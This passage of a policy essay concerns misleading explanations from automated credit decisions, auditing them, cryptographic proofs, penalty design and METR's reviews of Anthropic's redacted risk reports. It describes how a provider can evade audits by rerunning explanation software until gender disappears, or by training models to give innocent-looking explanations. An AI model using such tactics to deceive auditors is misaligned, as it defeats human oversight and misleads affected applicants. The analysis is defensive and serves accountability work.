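If the provider hands over its model, code, settings and random seeds, the auditor can regenerate each explanation and compare it with the one the recipient got. A mismatch proves that the provider didn't follow its stated procedure in that case. The auditor rarely has time to check every case, so the result depends on how many she samples.

In the simulation by Hinns and colleagues, eight of Bob's 100 explanations visibly broke his stated rule. If 8% of a large set of explanations do so, the probability that ten random checks miss all of them is $0.92^{10}$, or 43%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs the smallest $n$ for which

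$$0.92^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so } n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.92} \approx 35.9$$

That is 36 checks. Rarer departures take many more:

| Share of explanations that visibly break the rule | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 8% | 36 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

After 36 checks without a discrepancy, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 8% of the explanations visibly break the rule, but she can't rule out that some do.

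The auditor can improve her chances by sampling where the lender has the strongest motive to mislead. Suppose one applicant in ten is a woman, and the lender breaks its rule in 8% of the letters it sends to women but never in letters to men. Only 0.8% of all letters are affected, so she needs 373 checks if she samples from all the letters, but only 36 if she samples from the letters to women. She should also choose the cases herself, after the lender has sent the letters, so that it can't prepare a clean set.

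This arithmetic covers only departures that the auditor can see. If Bob reruns his software with different seeds until gender drops out and discloses only the last seed, every check will pass, however many the auditor makes.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can close some of these gaps without revealing the model. *ExpProof* requires the lender to prove that it applied an agreed version of LIME to its committed model. It also keeps either side from controlling the random seed. The lender commits to one random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and their sum determines the artificial cases that LIME tries. Bob therefore could not keep rerunning the software until gender disappeared from the explanation.

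The researchers tested the system on three credit and income datasets. For a neural network explained with standard LIME, the lender needed up to about 1.5 minutes to generate a proof on a server with 64 processors. The proof took up 13 kilobytes, and the applicant could verify it in 0.12 seconds. A version of LIME that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refusals would occupy the server for about ten days. A bank could afford that, but the tested models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models combined five or six decision trees.

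A valid proof shows where an explanation came from, but not whether it includes everything that matters. In the experiments, LIME was set to report the five most influential features, and one of the datasets had 14. If gender ranked sixth, the lender could send a list that omitted it, along with a valid proof.

A lender can also train its model so that the agreed method produces innocent-looking explanations. *ExpProof* acknowledges this and points to proofs of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such a proof for XGBoost, which builds models from decision trees. The lender proves that running the stated training algorithm on a committed dataset produces its model, so it can't have added an instruction to hide gender. It could still have tampered with the dataset before committing to it. *ZK-Value* (2026) applies similar techniques to Shapley scores, but those scores measure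 how much each training example is worth, so they don't explain why an applicant was refused.

In principle, a lender could use the same cryptography to prove more useful statements. For example, a regulator could require a proof that changing the gender entry would not have reversed the decision, and the lender would have to produce it or admit that it couldn't. But someone has to specify each statement to be proved. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to a letter's recipient, so no proof can establish that the letter omits nothing important.

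### Internal records

Records of what the provider knew can show that it saw a result and left it out. Recent reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, show how this works when a company cooperates.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research. As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the pace. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

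METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but many readers would have seen it differently if they had known how close the estimate was to two and that Anthropic thought two might be too low. The public version also left out Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high, so the omissions did not all favor the company. Only someone with both versions could have noticed any of this.

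METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published a broader study the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

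Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check most of its reasoning. The report states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which makes these omissions much less likely to mislead them.

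The terms of access matter as much as the amount. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier arrangement. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording and methods after its feedback but none of their conclusions. A veto is a problem even if the company never uses it. If companies can block critical reviews, the public may see only the favorable ones and have no way to tell how many are missing.

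Reviewers can also lead a company to correct its report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then published both its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report much as the update anticipated.

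The arrangement described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) may be the most useful one for auditing half-truths. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could compare what the company knew with what it planned to publish. That comparison can reveal only facts that someone wrote into the unredacted draft. If an engineer ran a test and discarded it, the test would not appear in either version, and a reviewer who depends on the company's cooperation might never learn of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions in the November study but accepted them as a condition of getting it. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows.

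## Deterrence and a workable standard of honesty

An auditor with good access will still miss many misleading explanations, so the penalty for those she finds has to make up for those she misses. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey how economists calculate such penalties, using a rule that Bentham put forward in 1789 and Becker revived in 1968. If a provider gains $g$ by misleading people and has to pay a penalty $F$ with probability $p$, it expects to lose $pF$. Misleading people leaves it worse off only if

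$$pF > g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > \frac{g}{p}$$

### How large the penalty has to be

In the hypothetical reader test of Bob's letter, the share of people who would contest the refusal rose from 10% to 60% once they knew about gender's role in it. A lender that left the same fact out of 1,000 letters would avoid about 500 challenges. If each challenge would have cost $2,000, the lender would save $1 million. With a 5% chance of detection, only a penalty above $20 million would deter it.

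| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $1 million gain |
|---|---|
| One in three | More than $3 million |
| 10% | More than $10 million |
| 5% | More than $20 million |
| 1% | More than $100 million |

Nobody has measured $p$ for misleading explanations. For corporate fraud, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only one-third of cases come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which came under extra scrutiny after the firm collapsed. The true share may be lower, because the paper's estimate of undetected fraud is a lower bound. Misleading letters are probably harder to detect than corporate fraud, since each recipient usually sees only her own.

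By this measure, some existing penalties are small. At a 5% chance of detection, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would deter only gains below $50,000. The GDPR's maximum fine of €20 million would deter gains below €1 million, or larger gains for companies with turnover above €500 million, but only if authorities always imposed the maximum.

Polinsky and Shavell usually set the penalty by dividing the harm, rather than the gain, by the probability of detection. This makes sense for pollution, since society may want a factory to go ahead if the savings from polluting exceed the damage. They note that some writers object to counting an offender's gains as a benefit to society. There is especially little reason to count a lender's gain from hiding discrimination, so the lender's penalty should cover the harm or the gain, whichever is larger.

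Fines can't rise without limit. A startup with $5 million cannot pay a $20 million fine. If the chance of detection is 5%, its expected fine is at most $250,000, so no fine would deter it from seeking a larger gain. Polinsky and Shavell also cite research suggesting that very high penalties can make juries reluctant to convict and lead offenders to work harder at avoiding detection. And the person who approves a misleading letter may keep a bonus while the shareholders pay the fine. Langevoort describes a similar conflict of interest in executives who delay bad news partly because they could lose their jobs if they announced it.

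The alternative is to raise $p$. Suppose a regulator audits one lender in ten each year and checks 36 letters to women at each. If an audited lender's letters to women visibly break its own rule 8% of the time, the regulator has a 95% chance of catching it. Because only one lender in ten is audited, $p$ is 9.5%, and the penalty needed to deter a $1 million gain is about $10.5 million. Auditing half of all lenders would reduce that penalty to about $2.1 million.

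This doesn't work against a lender that reruns its software until gender no longer appears in the output and reports only the last run. Its letters pass every check, so $p$ is close to zero and no realistic fine is large enough. Deterring it requires records of the runs it discarded.

The law also can't leave this to lawsuits by recipients. Polinsky and Shavell argue that private suits work well when victims know who injured them. Alice knows who refused her but is unaware that he misled her.

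### When silence gives bad news away

Penalties would matter less if people drew the right conclusions from what a provider leaves out. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed why people might do this. Suppose each seller knows the quality of its product, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. The seller can reveal the number or stay silent, but it can't lie.

If all the sellers stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would therefore reveal their number. The remaining sellers average 2, so those with a 3 now do better by revealing theirs too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also reveal theirs. Only the 1s stay silent, and buyers correctly assume that any silent seller has a 1.

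Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play almost exactly this game for 45 rounds. About 95% of sellers with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 did not. Hiding a 2 benefited sellers because buyers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Behavior eventually matched the theory only when players learned the true number after every round and took turns as buyer and seller. Some players without such feedback learned late in the sessions how often people disclosed each number, but their behavior still did not match the theory. A refused applicant is more like the players without feedback, since nobody tells her afterwards what the letter left out.

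Silence can also protect a seller when buyers reason perfectly. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their companies' future earnings. Later models build on the idea that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has anything to disclose. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) calls this the ambiguity of silence.

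To see the effect, suppose each seller has only an even chance of learning its number. Half of all sellers are then silent because they know nothing, and their products average 3. Sellers who know they have a 1 or 2, another 20% of the total, can hide among them. Buyers should value silence at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1.5}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 2.57$$

A seller with a 2 gains by hiding it, while a seller with a 3 still reveals it. The buyers have made no mistake.

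Alice was in this position because she didn't know whether Bob's software had ever tried changing the gender on her application. If the law required lenders to run that test on every refusal, and applicants knew it, a letter that didn't mention the result would look suspicious. Without such a duty, a provider can choose not to run the test. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 model in which sellers choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can demand it later. A standard of honesty must therefore require some testing as well as some disclosure.

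### What a ban on half-truths changes

Bob, however, told Alice part of the truth instead of staying silent. *On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* (Beyer and Dye, 2023) models a manager who may have two pieces of news and wants investors to value the company as highly as possible. *When It Comes to Half-Truths, No News Is Bad News* (Kinni, 2023) gives the example of a company that has lost one major customer and knows that another is likely to leave. If the law allows half-truths, the manager can announce both pieces of news, one or neither. If the law bans them, the manager can announce only both or neither.

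In the model, managers respond by disclosing a wider range of news, not by saying nothing. Investors can treat whatever the company announces as complete, so they discount it less, which makes moderately good news worth announcing. Investors also become more suspicious of silence. A summary of the same paper adds that managers disclose more under a broad definition of half-truths than under a narrow one, which counts against the "reasonably close fit" that the court required in *Newtyn*.

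Beyer and Dye also studied a duty to update, which requires managers to revise an earlier disclosure when new information contradicts it. In their model, this duty added information later without making managers more cautious at the start.

Beyer told Kinni that she was reluctant to base policy on these results, partly because real investors may not be fully rational. This concern matters even more for loan applicants. If silence doesn't make them suspicious, as it didn't for many buyers in the experiment, a ban could lead providers to say less without being penalized for it. It is safer to combine the ban with a duty to give reasons, so that providers cannot stay silent.

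As Gietzmann and Ostaszewski recount, Dye showed in a 2017 model that higher damages for nondisclosure, or a greater chance of detecting it, can lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation if a seller has hidden something are willing to pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive to the seller.

The result depends on the assumptions. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) found that it need not hold if managers' reputations also suffer enough. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski let managers receive news at any time and found that, within a certain range, increasing damages leads managers to switch from hiding some bad news to disclosing all of it. The evidence from real companies is more reassuring than Dye's model. Field, Lowry and Shu (2005) found that companies at higher risk of lawsuits were more likely to warn investors about poor earnings, and found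 some evidence that early disclosure reduced the risk.

The insurance effect works through the price that buyers pay, and Alice did not pay a price that depended on Bob's honesty. The effect therefore probably matters less for refusal letters than for statements to investors. Where it does matter, lawmakers could weaken it by sending part of the penalty to the state, so that the penalty deters the company without fully insuring the buyer.

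### Six requirements for an honest explanation

At present, people who receive an explanation mostly have to judge its quality themselves. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list seven ways an explanation can go wrong, including being unfaithful to the model, unstable, too complicated or cherry-picked. They also describe the tactic of giving people as little information as possible to discourage further questions. They support proposals to shift the burden of proof to developers of explanation software, who would have to tell regulators in advance how their explanations could cause harm.

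The following standard puts the burden on the provider. It is a synthesis, and the sources credited below each support only part of it.

1. The provider fixes its explanation specification before it sees any results and gives a dated copy to someone outside its control. Hinns and colleagues recommended fixed specifications and wanted regulators to agree on one for each field. The specification must allow explanations to mention protected attributes, or Bob could follow it faithfully and still mislead Alice.
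2. It keeps a record of every model, method, setting and random seed it tried, including the results it discarded. This extends the checklist by Sarpong and Commey to the alternatives that the provider rejected.
3. It gives specific reasons, as Regulation B requires, and adds any material fact without which they would mislead. The second half is the rule against half-truths in US securities law.
4. It tests important explanations on readers before using them. The legal basis for this is the FTC's net-impression standard, and the method is the comparison described for Bob's letter. Decisions about credit, jobs, housing and medical treatment would count as important, and so would public claims about a model's safety.
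5. A named senior person certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they know of no material omission. Langevoort considered a certificate of this kind for company reports and credits the legal scholar Ann Lipton with the idea.
6. If the provider learns that an explanation was misleading, it tells everyone who received it. This adapts the duty to update that Beyer and Dye modeled.

The log matters most, because it is the only way to catch a lender that reruns its software until gender no longer appears in the explanation. But the log is useless if the lender can delete entries. Software should therefore write it automatically, and the penalty for a missing log should be at least as large as the penalty for the half-truth it might have exposed. Otherwise, a lender with something to hide would be better off destroying the log and paying the smaller fine.

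Certification would stop executives from benefiting from ignorance, provided it requires them to inquire. US executives already certify that their companies' reports are accurate to the best of their knowledge. Langevoort explains that they must also set up internal controls on the information they receive, and that lawyers and auditors must report serious problems up the hierarchy. A lender would need a similar arrangement for its explanations, so that an engineer who sees the gender result has a duty to report it and someone to report it to.

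The duty to add material facts is stronger when someone has asked a question, as Alice did. Langevoort traces this idea to *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). Organ, a merchant, learned that the War of 1812 had ended, which would raise the price of tobacco, and bought a large amount from Laidlaw without telling him. The Supreme Court found no general duty to share the news. But Laidlaw had asked whether there was any news, and the Court sent that part of the case back for a decision on whether Organ had improperly taken advantage of him.

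### Matching the sanction to the state of mind

A provider should have to correct a misleading explanation whatever it knew, because the recipient needs the truth either way. Harsher sanctions should depend on fault:

| State of mind | Example | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | A software bug that reasonable checks would not have found | Correct the explanation and reconsider the decision |
| Negligence | The lender never tested what its letters left out | Also compensate recipients and pay a fine |
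| Recklessness | Executives ignored an engineer's warning, or certified the letters without asking questions | Also a larger fine, and a personal penalty for the certifier |
| Intent | The lender saw the gender result and hid it | Also a ban from similar jobs and, in serious cases, prosecution |

The formula $g/p$ can guide the size of the fine at each level. A negligent lender's gain is the money it saved by not checking. If a check would have cost $50,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, a fine above $1 million makes checking worthwhile. A lender that deliberately hid the result gained more and probably made detection less likely, so the same formula gives a much larger fine. If a provider finds and reports its own mistake, its fine should not be scaled up by dividing by $p$, since the mistake is already known.

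Polinsky and Shavell give a reason for reserving the personal sanctions for people at fault. A fine transfers money with little loss to society, but imprisonment harms the prisoner and costs the state money. If liability depends on fault, people can avoid the sanction by meeting the standard, so the threat deters them without anyone going to prison. The argument assumes that courts don't make mistakes, but they do, especially about what someone knew. This is another reason to require good evidence before imposing a ban.

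This scheme is stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter, but a lender that made an innocent mistake would only have to send a second letter and review the application again.

### The letter Alice should have received

Before taking any applications, Bob would have registered his rule of reporting the change that alters the fewest features, with gender among the features it may alter. His software would have logged every result. It would also have switched the gender entry on each refused application and reported whether the decision changed. Under the standard, he could have written this:

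> We refused your application because of your income, your years of work and your gender. We would have approved the same application if it had listed you as male. As a woman, you would have needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. You can contest this decision.

The letter still contains the advice that helped Alice get a loan two years later. But she now knows she has another option, and she can see what it is without understanding the model.

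No sensible lender would want to send this letter, because it admits to discrimination. The requirement to write it would probably have its main effect earlier, when Bob realised what he would have to say and took gender out of the model. An honest letter would cost the lender money, and so would a dishonest one if the record were good enough to expose it.

Removing gender would leave the problem of proxies, where the required explanation is less obvious. The lender in the segregated town could comply by writing that it refused the applicant because of her area, and that its model does not use ethnicity but refuses everyone in her ethnic group because area and ethnicity always match. In a real town the match would be looser, and a regulator would have to decide how close it must be before the lender has to mention it.

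If Bob had discovered the role of gender only after six months, the duty to correct would have required him to write to Alice again. She would have lost six months instead of two years.

### Which parts have been tried

Each requirement has some precedent, but no regulator appears to have tried them together.

| Requirement | Closest existing practice | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | Published testing plans for drug trials, as in *Apellis* | A specification set by regulators for explaining credit models |
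| Record of alternatives | METR's comparison of Anthropic's redacted and unredacted drafts | Complete logs of discarded explanations |
| Specific reasons and material facts | Regulation B and US securities law | One half-truth rule for all automated decisions |
| Reader test | The FTC's net-impression standard and laboratory experiments on explanations | Routine tests of refusal letters before lenders use them |
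| Certification | Executives' certificates for company reports | A certificate that an explanation omits nothing material |
| Correction | The duty to update in securities law, which some courts do not recognise | Routine corrections to past applicants |

Precedent for a measure also doesn't show that the measure reduces deception. Dyck and colleagues estimate that on average 10% of large public companies in the United States commit securities fraud each year, despite the rule against half-truths. The reader test has the best experimental support for measuring whether people are mistaken, but nobody has shown that requiring the test would change how providers write.

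### Objections

A duty to add facts could make the important one harder to find. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who gets a list of the 100 most important features, when she only needed to know that $200 more income would have been enough. In another of their examples, a credit officer can't make sense of scores for 20 features and stops using an accurate model. The bar-exam experiment also showed that extra material can lead people to follow a biased model.

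The standard limits this by requiring only material facts. The reader test also penalises a provider that hides the gender result in the ninth paragraph, because readers who miss it will keep the false belief. A lender could put the few decisive facts in the letter and the full specification in a file for auditors. This won't always work, because some decisions depend on many small factors. In those cases, an honest lender may have to say in the letter that no short list of reasons would be accurate.

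Trade secrets are a more serious problem in some fields than in others. Martens and colleagues point out that telling an applicant she needed an income above $3,000 reveals the bank's threshold, and that competitors could reconstruct a model from enough explanations. Explaining fraud detection is riskier, because if a bank tells customers that it flags round amounts such as $500, criminals will stop using them.

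A provider with a good reason for secrecy should be able to withhold a detail if it says it is doing so and gives the detail to a regulator or court. SB 53 and the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment already point in this direction. But secrecy should not excuse leaving out the effect of a protected attribute. The bank can tell Alice that gender changed the result without revealing the formula, and knowing that gender mattered wouldn't help a fraudster much.

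Providers might also respond by saying less. The law can prevent this in refusal letters, which are mandatory, but not in blog posts about a model's safety. Beyer and Dye's model suggests that this fear is exaggerated, though the investors in it are more alert than most readers. The public loses little if a company drops a misleading boast, but it would lose more if lawyers persuaded researchers to stop publishing useful, if partial, findings. Providers should therefore be able to avoid liability for voluntary statements by stating prominently what they did not test or chose not to report.

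The hardest objection to answer is that "material" and "misleading" are too vague for a provider to know in advance what to include. Courts do rule on what counts, as in *Newtyn*, but only years later, and their rulings tend to reward vague wording. A regulator could give clearer guidance by publishing standard questions for each kind of decision and a maximum acceptable score on the reader test, such as 10 percentage points. A provider that met the limit and kept its records would owe a correction, but no fine, if a court later disagreed. The questions would still miss any fact nobody had thought of.

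Some of this would be expensive for small firms. A reader test with 600 people that cost $3,000 (an invented figure) would add 30 cents to each of 10,000 letters but $30 to each of 100. Small lenders could share tests and specifications through their software suppliers, and since most letters follow a template, each one doesn't need its own test. Regulators could also waive the reader test for decisions with minor consequences. Martens and colleagues calculate that a card company explaining 100 million ordinary transactions a day at one cent each would spend $1 million a day on explanations nobody wants. But exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because they can't pay large fines and are therefore the least deterred by them.

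### Replacing the model instead

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues for replacing complex models with ones that people can read. Hinns and colleagues cite this approach as a way to avoid the opacity of complex models and the opportunities they give for manipulation. If Bob used a public scorecard that took points away from women, he would find it hard to hide the penalty.

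Two results support this view. In the bail experiment, few participants trusted the discriminatory model when they could read it, but most trusted it after seeing a well-chosen surrogate. The five types of model that Thackshanaramana compared were about equally accurate, so using a simpler model may lose little accuracy on this kind of data. A provider that wants to use a complex model for high-stakes decisions should have to show that no readable model does about as well.

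Half-truths would still be possible with readable models, though. Regulation B would still let a lender choose between two ways of picking reasons from a scorecard. A scorecard that used area in the segregated town would be readable, but it wouldn't show that the lender refused an entire ethnic group. There is also no readable substitute yet for a large language model that reads applications and writes letters. All these cases would still require the duty to add material facts, but a published scorecard would make that duty much easier to enforce. If publication raised the chance of detection from 5% to 50%, a penalty just above $2 million would deter the lender from seeking its $1 million gain.
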